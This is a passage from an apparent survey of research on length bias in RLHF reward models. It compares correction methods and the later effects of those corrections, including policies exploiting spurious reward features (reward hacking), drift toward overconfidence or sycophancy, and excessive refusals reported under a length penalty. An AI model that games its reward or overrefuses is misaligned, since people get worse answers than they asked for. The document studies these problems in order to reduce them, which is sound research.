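where one group $g$ contains the pairs with a longer preferred answer and the other the pairs with a shorter one. A reward model gains nothing here from length alone. If it scores the longer answer $b$ points higher, its loss is $\log(1+e^{-b})$ on the first group and $\log(1+e^{b})$ on the second, and the larger of the two is smallest at $b=0$.

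Invariant risk minimization uses several datasets, called environments, in which the spurious feature predicts the label to different degrees. It looks for features on which the same final weights are best in every environment. In the noisiest case of the earlier example, the best weight on length is 0.27 when length and quality have a correlation of 0.3 and 0.09 when the correlation is 0.1. Without length, the best weight on the model's measure of quality is 0.10 in both environments. An invariant reward model must therefore drop length, even though length would improve its accuracy in each environment.

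Ye and colleagues point out that such methods rely on annotations of the spurious features, which preference data rarely include. Length is an exception because a program can count tokens. For tone or flattery, a person or another model has to judge every answer, and that judge may also be biased. Even with length, the pairs in which the shorter answer is preferred may contain more careless labels, and group-robust training would then focus on fitting those labels. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models already tended to memorize such pairs without learning when a short answer is better.

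Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, adapt the idea of invariance to reward models. They want a reward that would stay the same if an answer's length had been different and everything that does not depend on length had stayed as it was. Preference data rarely contain the same answer at two lengths, so they enforce a weaker condition that follows from this one, which is that scores have the same distribution at every length. They sort the answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$:

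$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r_\theta),\,P_{m'}(r_\theta)\big)$$

$P_m(r_\theta)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are by finding the function, within a chosen class, whose average differs most between them. Unlike a penalty on correlation, it also detects curved relationships between length and reward.

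The condition is too strict if longer answers really are better on average, because even a perfect reward model would score the bins differently. A second version of the method applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which lets preferred answers be longer. Wang and colleagues also allow for the possibility that length directly influences annotators' labels. In that case, the error is in the labels, as may also happen with sycophancy, and removing length from the reward corrects for that error rather than for a shortcut.

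### Changing the data

Another approach is to add preference pairs that the data lack. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler. Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting other information. A classifier then checked whether the meaning was preserved where it should be, which left about 470,000 pairs of each kind.

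The rewrites that keep the meaning can also test for length bias. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer $A$ above a short answer $B$. Shortening $A$ to the length of $B$ gives $A'$. If the model scores $B$ above $A'$, the comparison has flipped. Kim and colleagues call a pair biased when more than half of its comparisons flip. By this rule, a three-billion-parameter reward model was biased on 47 percent of the pairs.

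They then trained reward models on 412,286 of the new pairs. In about half of these, an original answer $A$ is preferred to a version $A''$ of the same length with worse content. These labels are fairly reliable, since GPT-4o-mini wrote $A''$ to be worse. The rest come from the flipped comparisons and mark $B$ as preferred to $A'$. These labels come from the reward model itself, on the assumption that it scores content correctly once the lengths match. But the annotators had preferred $A$ to $B$. If shortening $A$ removed nothing of value, the new label contradicts theirs, so using this half of the data assumes that they chose $A$ for its length.

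Kim and colleagues tested the retrained models on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Accuracy rose from 24.9 to 49.3 percent, meaning that the retrained model chose the longer answer about half the time, down from three times out of four. On RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, all five models in the comparison averaged between 48.6 and 50.6 percent. Both results are close to chance, so they show that retraining removed the preference for length but not that a preference for quality replaced it. The factual part of RewardBench 2 gave a more encouraging result. Accuracy there rose from 36.4 to 46.1 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four answers. In mathematics, however, it fell from 35.0 to 24.4 percent.

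The policies improved more than expected from these accuracies. A three-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO on the original reward model won 28.5 percent of comparisons with a Llama 2 chat model. Using the retrained reward model instead raised the win rate to 32.6 percent, made answers 45 percent shorter, and raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.0 to 37.2 percent. Shorter answers alone cannot explain the gain, because Kim and colleagues also trained a policy with ODIN, an earlier method, that shortened answers about as much but won only 11.3 percent of comparisons.

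It is unclear how a reward model that scored near chance on the benchmarks could improve a policy's answers. The deliberately worsened answers may resemble the vague text a small model often writes, so the reward model may have learned to penalize a fault that mattered during PPO but was rare in the benchmarks.

### Changing the training

Shen and colleagues proposed the first of these methods, a product of experts, in 2023. One expert is meant to learn what people want, while a second, biased expert learns to predict preference from length. The method adds noise to the biased expert's input text to obscure the meaning and keep that expert from learning anything besides length.

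Multiplying the two experts' probabilities for a pair and rescaling gives $\sigma(a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are their score differences, so combining the experts means adding their scores. When the biased expert already predicts the label well, the loss is small and the main expert learns little from the pair. The main expert learns most from pairs in which length predicts the wrong label.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put both parts into one network. Two linear output layers, or heads, read the same internal representation and produce a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. During training, their sum has to predict the preference labels under the Bradley–Terry loss. Two further terms separate them:

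$$\mathcal{L}^L=\big|\rho(r^Q,\mathrm{len})\big|-\rho(r^L,\mathrm{len}),\qquad \mathcal{L}^O=\big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|$$

The first term pushes the correlation $\rho$ between the quality score and length toward zero and the correlation between the length score and length toward one. The second makes the weights of the two heads, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, perpendicular. Setting $W_Q$ to zero could satisfy both terms, so Chen and colleagues fix the scale of the weights. Policy training uses only the quality head.

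ODIN was trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and rated. Compared with a standard reward model, it reduced Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length from 0.422 to 0.008, while held-out accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. Accuracy rose from 39.3 to 45.4 percent when the preferred answer was shorter, which is still worse than guessing, and fell from 86.8 to 82.4 percent when it was longer. Since the preferred answer was longer in 66 percent of the test pairs, these figures imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher about 73 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the standard model.

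A reward model's scores can have almost no correlation with length even if it usually prefers the longer answer. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so a network can add any constant to all its scores for one prompt without changing the loss. Suppose the answers to one prompt have 50 and 100 tokens and scores of 1/3 and 4/3, and the answers to another have 200 and 250 tokens and scores of 0 and 1. The longer answer to each prompt scores one point higher, but the correlation between length and score across all four answers is zero. ODIN computes its correlations across prompts, separately for preferred and rejected answers, so its penalty never compares the lengths within a pair. It is unknown whether ODIN's network shifted its scores in this way, but its accuracies are what one would expect if it had.

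The better evidence for ODIN comes from the policies trained with it. Chen and colleagues first tried to control length by adjusting the reinforcement learning settings. A stronger KL penalty kept answers short but lowered their quality, and they found no simple rule for choosing all the settings. They then trained many policies and plotted GPT-4's ratings against average length. At every average length above 210 tokens, the best policies trained with ODIN scored higher than the best ones trained with a standard reward model, even though the standard runs had more computing power and could also use a length penalty. Eight students, comparing policies of similar average length, also preferred the ones trained with ODIN. Because the lengths were similar, a preference for long answers is unlikely to explain the results. Removing length from the reward seems to have let these policies improve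 in other ways.

Ye and colleagues extend the approach to several features at once. Their method is called PRISM but has no connection with the preference dataset of that name. Let $\Phi_j(y)$ be the value of feature $j$, such as length, for an answer $y$. For each pair, PRISM computes how similar the two answers are on these features,

$$K(y_w,y_l)=\sum_j \alpha_j\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y_w)-\Phi_j(y_l)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\Big),$$

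where the weights $\alpha_j$ sum to 1 and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity falls off. The loss subtracts this similarity from the score difference and adds a penalty for any correlation between the reward and a feature across a batch of $N$ pairs:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})-\lambda_1 K_i\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\rho(r_\theta,\Phi_j)^2$$

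When two answers are alike in length and tone, $K$ is close to 1 and the preferred answer must outscore the other by more to reach the same loss. Pairs that the shortcuts cannot explain therefore count for more in training. The effect is small because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. For a pair with equal scores, it raises the gradient on each score from 0.500 to at most 0.525. The correlation penalty has the same loophole as ODIN's because it also compares answers across prompts.

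A program measures each answer's length and vocabulary variety, and GPT-4o rates its sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. This makes up for the lack of annotations, but what counts as flattery then depends on GPT-4o's judgment. Helpfulness is also an odd choice of shortcut, since a reward model is supposed to reward it.

On RewardBench, PRISM scored 87.8 percent, compared with 84.7 percent for a standard reward model on the same base model. RM-Bench is a more direct test because it varies the style of right and wrong answers, and at its Hard level the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. PRISM had the best overall average on RM-Bench, 71.0 percent, and its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. But at the Hard level it preferred the right answer only 46.9 percent of the time, and five of the twelve other reward models in the comparison did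 better. Those models had different training data, so the comparison does not show how much PRISM improved on ordinary training. The Hard result does show, as earlier results did, that a reward model's scores can stop correlating with style overall while style still leads it to prefer the wrong answer in a pair.

Ye and colleagues also used PRISM to choose the best of eight answers and to label pairs for DPO. They report that the resulting answers were of moderate length and had higher win rates than those obtained with a standard reward model or ODIN.

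### Correcting the scores

It is also possible to leave the reward model alone and correct its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that every score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(\mathrm{len}(y))$$

To estimate the length bias $b$ at a given length, the method fits a weighted straight line to the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the most weight to those closest in length. It repeats the fit with less weight on outliers, then subtracts the fitted value from the score. The method requires no training or preference labels, and it can correct 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

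It also requires the strongest assumption about length. The fitted line includes everything that changes with length, so subtracting it removes only bias if longer answers are no better on average, which Huang and colleagues state as their first assumption. In the example with a noisy reading of quality, length and quality correlate at 0.3, so scores would rise with length even if the reward model measured quality perfectly. Subtracting the trend from those scores would leave $q-0.3\,\ell$ and reduce accuracy on similar pairs from 100 to 90 percent. In the noisiest case, where the weight on length is the larger problem, the same correction brings accuracy on pairs where length is uninformative back up from 57 to 60 percent.

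Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Accuracy rose for most models, and the five that got worse lost at most about a point. The largest average gain, 3.11 points, came from combining the regression with a fixed penalty per character. The penalty alone also improved accuracy noticeably, even though it left the average correlation at 0.209, partly because it made some models favor short answers.

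The gain in accuracy supports the shortcut explanation, because RewardBench is new data for these models and the correction added no information about quality. Two further tests also support it. Huang and colleagues used eight strongly biased reward models to rank the language models on AlpacaEval, and the rankings agreed better with people's votes on Chatbot Arena after the correction. When they labeled DPO pairs with the corrected scores instead of the original ones, length-controlled win rates rose by about 9.5 points for a Llama 3 policy and 7 points for a Gemma 2 policy.

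Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, replace the local lines with one flexible curve and use it to retrain the reward model. They call the method FiMi-RM. First they train a reward model as usual. A small second network, which sees only the length of each answer, then learns to predict the reward model's scores. Finally, they continue to train the reward model on the preference pairs with an added penalty on the correlation between its scores and the predictions $\hat r$:

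$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\big|\rho\big(r_\theta,\hat r(\mathrm{len})\big)\big|$$

The two networks take turns every eight steps, so that the curve can follow the reward model as it changes.

On dialogues from Anthropic, the fitted curve rose steeply and almost linearly up to 100 tokens, then more slowly up to 200, and showed no clear trend beyond that. A fixed penalty per token would therefore keep lowering the reward past 200 tokens, where there is no clear length bias to correct. But the curve's shape is not enough to tell how much of it is bias, because useful detail could also have diminishing returns. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether human preference is independent of length.

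With a seven-billion-parameter reward model choosing the best of eight answers, FiMi-RM shortened the chosen answers from 170 to 146 tokens and raised the win rate from 74.0 to 75.3 percent. ODIN shortened them further, to 123 tokens, but slightly lowered the win rate, to 73.3 percent. Under DPO, FiMi-RM shortened answers from 180 to 140 tokens and raised the win rate from 71.2 to 72.2 percent. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, the win rate under DPO stayed about the same. FiMi-RM's gains in win rate are small, but they are more encouraging because its answers were shorter and GPT-4, the judge, usually favors longer ones.

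### Finding shortcuts during training

DynaCF (Liu et al., 2026) identifies during training the pairs on which the reward model currently depends on surface features, whereas the methods described so far treat length as a problem in every pair or at every length. It uses simple rules to edit the preferred answer by removing bold text and bullet points, cutting repetition and filler, or toning down confident phrases. The rules shorten an answer only if it is much longer than the rejected one. In mathematics and code, the edits must keep every number.

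Let $m_i$ be the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, and $m_{i,k}$ its lead after edit $k$ of $K$. The sensitivity of the pair and its weight in the loss are

$$s_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}|m_i-m_{i,k}|+\frac{\mu}{K}\sum_k \mathbb{1}[m_{i,k}<0],\qquad w_i=\max(0.1,\;1-s_i).$$

The second sum counts the edits that make the rejected answer win, and $\mu$ sets how much each one matters. If a preferred answer leads by 1.2 points and one edit reduces the lead to 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the pair keeps 70 percent of its weight. If the edit turns the lead into a deficit of 0.1, the pair keeps the minimum of 10 percent. The weights depend on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score would double the changes in the lead.

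Liu and colleagues trained two reward models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and compared them with standard models that had the same base models and training data. At the Hard level of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for the model with four billion parameters and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for the one with eight billion. Accuracy hardly changed at the Easy level, where style favors the right answer. This pattern is close to what the shortcut explanation predicts. However, the smaller model still did no better than guessing on the Hard pairs, and the gain cannot be credited to length alone because the edits change formatting, tone and length together.

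Accuracy depended on when and how often Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity. When they measured it only once, before training, accuracy at the Hard level fell to 38.5 percent, below that of ordinary training. Measuring it once after a short warm-up gave 40.2 percent, and more frequent measurements gave steadily better results. Reweighting alone therefore cannot explain the improvement. The results also support the view that a reward model comes to rely on a surface feature during training, so a fixed list of suspicious pairs would miss many of the ones that matter.

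They also tried training on the edited answers as additional preference pairs, much as Kim and colleagues had done. This lowered the overall RM-Bench score from 73.1 percent to between 71.8 and 72.6 percent, depending on how much the added pairs counted. One explanation is that some edits remove something useful, and training on those answers teaches the reward model that what was removed does not matter. When the edited answers are used only for measurement, a bad edit just gives its pair the wrong weight.

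### Whether reward models judge better without length

Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs cannot show whether a reward model judges quality better, because length also helps predict which answer is preferred in those pairs. Chen and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also report accuracy separately for pairs where the preferred answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. Averaging these two accuracies gives an estimate of how accurate the reward model would be if length did not predict the preferred answer, as long as neither kind of pair became easier or harder. The last column, calculated from the same figures, gives the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the longer answer higher.

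| Data and reward model | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | Average | Longer answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, standard | 86.8% | 39.3% | 63.1% | 78% |
| OpenAssistant, ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 63.9% | 73% |
| Anthropic dialogues, standard | 80.1% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 64% |
| Anthropic dialogues, ODIN | 78.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% | 63% |
| Anthropic dialogues, FiMi-RM | 71.2% | 67.4% | 69.3% | 55% |

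FiMi-RM considerably changed the reward model's preference for length but hardly changed its average accuracy, because the model gained about as much accuracy on one kind of pair as it lost on the other.

The example with a noisy reading of quality gives a rough estimate of the gain that should have appeared. With a noise variance of 2, its reward model is right on 71.0 percent of similar pairs, close to the standard model's 70.8 percent on the Anthropic dialogues. Ignoring length should lower this to 69.6 percent and raise accuracy on balanced data from 68.1 to 69.6 percent. FiMi-RM's overall accuracy was lower, as expected, at 69.0 percent, but its accuracy on balanced data did not show the expected gain. With about 5,000 test pairs, each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a gain of 1.5 points could have gone unnoticed. The result is still discouraging for the hope that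 the standard model had already learned a good reading of quality and that removing the shortcut would be enough to reveal it.

Equal accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter is not necessarily the right goal, either. If longer answers tend to be better, the gap in quality will usually be wider when the better answer is also the longer one, so even a reward model that ignored length would be more accurate on those pairs.

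The methods differ in what they assume about length, and researchers have not tested them all at the same stages:

| Method | Assumption about length | What it needs | Fixed pairs | Best-of-n | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' rewritten pairs | Can change while content stays the same | A language model to rewrite answers | Yes | No | PPO |
| ODIN | Should not correlate with quality | Token counts | Yes | Yes | PPO, DPO and ReMax, a simpler alternative to PPO |
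| PRISM | Should not correlate with reward, like other listed features | Character counts, and GPT-4o's ratings for tone | Yes | Yes | DPO |
| Local regression | Longer answers are no better on average | A few hundred scored answers | Yes | No | DPO |
| FiMi-RM | All of the fitted curve is bias | Token counts and a second network | Yes | Yes | DPO |
| DynaCF | Harmful only where the reward model relies on it | Rules for editing answers | Yes | No | No |

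DynaCF and the local regression have the best support for accuracy on new data, but DynaCF has no policy test. Many of the policy results rely on length-controlled win rates. Like the local regression, this measure discards some of the value of longer answers if they contain useful information, so a policy with shorter answers will score better than readers would rate it. Raw win rates for shorter answers and comparisons at equal length avoid this problem, and on those measures the gains are smaller but mostly remain.

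## What happens after length is removed

Removing a reward model's preference for long answers can cause it to penalize length instead, an error researchers call overcorrection. The policy may also shift toward another feature that people do not value, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

### Reward models that penalize long answers

The wordy math solutions from *One Bias After Another* make overcorrection easy to measure. The problems come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. The researchers had a language model attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be wordier, averaging 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is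 in its original or wordier form.

None of the five reward models tested did so. The oldest, built on the language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions had their original lengths, but it usually chose the correct solution once that solution was wordy, so it was probably responding to length rather than correctness. Several of the four newer models had the opposite bias and chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was wordy. A reader might also prefer a 171-word solution to a 477-word one, but not if the shorter one is wrong. Each comparison is between solutions to the same problem, so the penalty for length cannot come from harder problems having longer solutions.

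The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the paper suggests that this caused the reversal. That is plausible, but the experiment did not compare models trained with and without the curation. Three of the four newer models also share a training pipeline, so they are not independent cases.

The penalty on wordy mathematics may not extend to other kinds of questions. When Lamparth and colleagues tested the same five reward models on AlpacaEval, three of the newer four gave slightly higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. At least one model must therefore penalize wordy mathematics while slightly favoring longer answers on AlpacaEval.

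### Projecting out a length direction

The remedy in *One Bias After Another* changes the reward model's internal representation of an answer. Before it outputs a score, the reward model represents the prompt and answer as a vector of activations $\mathbf{h}$, which a final layer turns into a number. The researchers average this vector over wordy correct solutions and over concise ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the difference to length 1. The result, $\mathbf{p}$, is the direction in which the representation typically moves when a solution becomes wordier. They then remove whatever part of $\mathbf{h}$ lies along it:

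$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Suppose $\mathbf{p} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a concise answer has $\mathbf{h} = (2, 1)$. Its component along $\mathbf{p}$ is $0.6\times 2 + 0.8\times 1 = 2$, so the projection leaves $(2,1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. If a wordier version lies 3 units further along $\mathbf{p}$, it has $\mathbf{h} = (3.8, 3.4)$ and a component of 5, and the projection again leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The final layer now receives the same input for both versions, so they get the same score whether the reward model used to favor length or penalize it.

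On GSM8K, the projection significantly reduced both DeBERTa's preference for wordy solutions and the newer models' penalty on them, without lowering accuracy on concise solutions. The paper also reports no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. The method assumes that wordiness moves the representations of most answers in about the same direction and that useful content does not. This is reasonable for math solutions with extra words but no extra substance. In an answer to a medical question, added facts might move the representation in the same direction as padding, and the projection would then remove the credit for both.

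### Letting the prompt set the weight on length

Bu and colleagues found overcorrection in ordinary preference data, using reward models trained on WebGPT. They compared an uncorrected reward model with one trained on length-balanced data, one trained with ODIN, and their own method, which adapts the weight on length to the prompt. They also trained a policy on each:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when the shorter answer is preferred | Errors when the longer answer is preferred | Policy's mean length | Wins and losses against the uncorrected policy |
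|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 64% | 19% | 261 tokens | – |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 37% | 44% | 125 tokens | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39% | 45% | 206 tokens | 28% and 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 47% | 30% | 228 tokens | 37% and 28% |

Balancing and ODIN greatly reduced errors on pairs where annotators preferred the shorter answer, but more than doubled errors on the other pairs. The policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model, whose answers averaged 198 tokens.

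Unlike ODIN, the adaptive method keeps the length score $r^L$ during policy training. A third head reads only the prompt and sets the weight $a(x)$ that length should have:

$$r(x,y) = r^{Q}(x,y) + a(x)\,r^{L}(x,y)$$

Suppose the longer of two answers trails by 0.4 points on quality but leads by 1 point on length. If the prompt asks for a full explanation and $a(x) = 0.8$, the longer answer wins by 0.4 points. If the prompt asks for a single fact and $a(x) = 0.1$, it loses by 0.3.

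Averaged over the two kinds of pairs, accuracy is 61.5 percent for the adaptive model and 58.2 percent for the uncorrected one, a clearer gain than ODIN or FiMi-RM showed in the earlier comparison. The policy results are also encouraging, because GPT-4o, which judged the answers and may favor length, preferred the adaptive policy's answers to the uncorrected policy's longer ones.

Bu and colleagues also tested whether the weight on length changes sensibly with the question. For questions from the four Reddit forums mentioned earlier, they lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured reliance on length by the difference in accuracy. Across the forums, the adaptive model's reliance followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than ODIN's did, though four forums are too few to establish a general pattern.

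The adaptive model was also more accurate than the uncorrected one on Anthropic's dialogues (65.1 against 63.4 percent), but it was less accurate on Stack (59.1 against 60.7 percent) and slightly less accurate with each of two other base models. It was more accurate than balancing and ODIN in all of these comparisons, so a weight that depends on the prompt seems to harm accuracy less than removing length everywhere.

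### From one shortcut to another

Image classifiers provide a precedent for bias substitution. In the toy task with stars and moons, the network sorted pictures by location. If the shapes in the training pictures were placed at random, the number of white pixels would still separate stars from moons, so the network could learn that instead and still ignore shape. Lamparth and colleagues cite *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) for the general problem that multiple shortcuts occur together and mitigating one can amplify others.

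A classifier has to be retrained before it can adopt a second shortcut, but the confidence a policy expresses can shift with the length of its answers, as lists did in the earlier illustration. Suppose longer answers tend to express less confidence because hedges take up words, with a correlation of −0.2. A reward that makes answers 3 standard deviations longer would then also lower confidence by 0.6 standard deviations. Removing that reward would reverse the drop, and penalizing length as well would raise confidence further.

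Lamparth and colleagues tested for such a shift by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, with GRPO. The reward was the score from a fixed eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty of $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three penalty strengths, $\lambda$ = 0, 4 and 8. They then asked each policy 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was correct. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

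| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Correct answer stated with more confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the strongest penalty, the policies were wrong more often, slightly more confident, and worse at signaling which of their answers to trust. All three changes were statistically significant. Training without a penalty caused none of them, so the penalty must be responsible. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as harmful substitution, in which optimization pressure moved from length to confidence.

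### How much the experiment can show

The experiment shows that a length penalty can make a policy less accurate and more confident without lowering its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. It is less clear whether the policy exploited confidence as a second shortcut. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for only 0.04. The drop in accuracy is also hard to explain as a side effect of brevity, because a trivia answer needs only a few words. The penalty may have damaged the policy more generally in a way that MMLU did not detect.

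A direct test would check whether the reward model scores confident answers higher than less confident ones of the same length. Lamparth and colleagues did not run this test, although they expect it to confirm their interpretation. They rely on earlier evidence that reward models favor stated confidence and penalize hedging. Some of that evidence comes from *One Bias After Another*, but Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and Mykel Kochenderfer co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent support.

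There was also little length bias to remove in this setting. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, though a 256-token limit during training may have restricted their growth. The weaker penalty brought the average to 188 tokens, close to the original 192, with no statistically clear loss of accuracy. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty made answers shorter than they had been before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about penalizing length too heavily than about removing a learned preference for it.

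The results also varied between runs. For TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty, the 95 percent interval is 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give a margin of about 3 points either way, so most of the uncertainty must come from differences between the four seeds. All the runs used the same small language model, reward model and set of training prompts. They can establish that this kind of failure occurs, but not how often it would occur with larger models or with the correction methods described earlier, which don't use a fixed penalty per token.

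Two papers by other researchers offer partial support, as Lamparth and colleagues describe them. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tested a length penalty under PPO on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The policy's win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals. But the evidence about refusals was qualitative and included no comparison with a policy trained without the penalty. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) examined the same Skywork reward model and found that it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong language model disliked, including fabricated quotations and triple spaces between words. The reward model therefore has other weaknesses that a policy could exploit, but the study did not test confidence or train a policy.

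Sycophancy could also change when length does. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore increase sycophancy, but in the GRPO experiment the rate at which policies abandoned correct answers under pressure did not change significantly. Correlations between length and other features are therefore useful for choosing what to measure, but don't establish that those features will change.

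### Why a fixed test set can miss the difference

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimized on the original reward with one optimized on the corrected reward. The correction succeeds if true quality rises and the average of every other spurious feature stays the same. If quality does not rise and another spurious feature changes, they call the result substitution. If quality falls and no other spurious feature changes, they call it overcorrection, even if the reward model has not begun to penalize length.

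Their first theorem is that every score computed on a fixed audit distribution can be the same for these outcomes, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Suppose a reward model adds length, confidence and quality with equal weights, $\beta = 1$, and the correction removes length. The three features are uncorrelated on the audit distribution. The table shows what happens with four reference policies. Each feature is in standard deviations, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated throughout.

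| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality rises, but so does confidence |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the last row, the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better, so rewarding length also raised quality, and removing that reward lowers it. In the first row, the longer answers tend to be worse, so the same correction raises quality. All four cases use the same reward model, correction and audit answers, so any accuracy or correlation measured on those answers is also the same.

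The table follows the proof except in the direction of the change in confidence. The proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so in the proof confidence falls when length is removed. Lamparth and colleagues count any rise or fall in another spurious feature as a redirection, which covers more than a policy exploiting a second shortcut. By their definition, a correction that made answers better, shorter and less overconfident would not be a clean success.

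The proof also requires the audit answers to have a different distribution from the reference policy's answers. If they came from the reference policy and $\beta$ were known, one could weight each answer by $\exp(r_\theta/\beta)$ to estimate what the optimized policy would do. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy often produces answers that the reference policy rarely produces. Most benchmarks meet the theorem's condition because their answers come from other models.

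Audit scores can still be useful, because the theorem establishes only that they can fail to distinguish the outcomes. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) found that ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. A benchmark score can therefore help predict how a policy will turn out, but it cannot replace examining the policy.

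By the second theorem, measuring both optimized policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from defining the outcomes by changes in the two policies' average quality and features. In practice, someone still has to judge true quality and decide which features to measure. If the researcher in the table had not measured confidence, the third case would have looked like overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues therefore say that such a test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures.

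### Calibration within prompts

A correction can also appear to work because the audit compares answers across prompts, while best-of-n and policy training choose between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues found this when they tested the local regression from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which subtracts the overall trend of reward with length. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, it raised the average slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

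Subtracting the overall length trend from rewards can penalize longer answers to a prompt even where there was no length bias. Suppose some prompts tend to get both longer answers and higher scores, so that the reward rises by 1 point per 100 tokens across the dataset, although length makes no difference among answers to any one prompt. Subtracting the trend removes the correlation across the dataset, but it also takes half a point from an answer relative to one that is 50 tokens shorter and responds to the same prompt.

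The next table shows the correlation between reward and length within prompts on AlpacaEval, before and after two corrections. The length-controlled win rates compare the answers each corrected reward model selected with those the uncorrected model selected.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Calibrated | Win rate | Projected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
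| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

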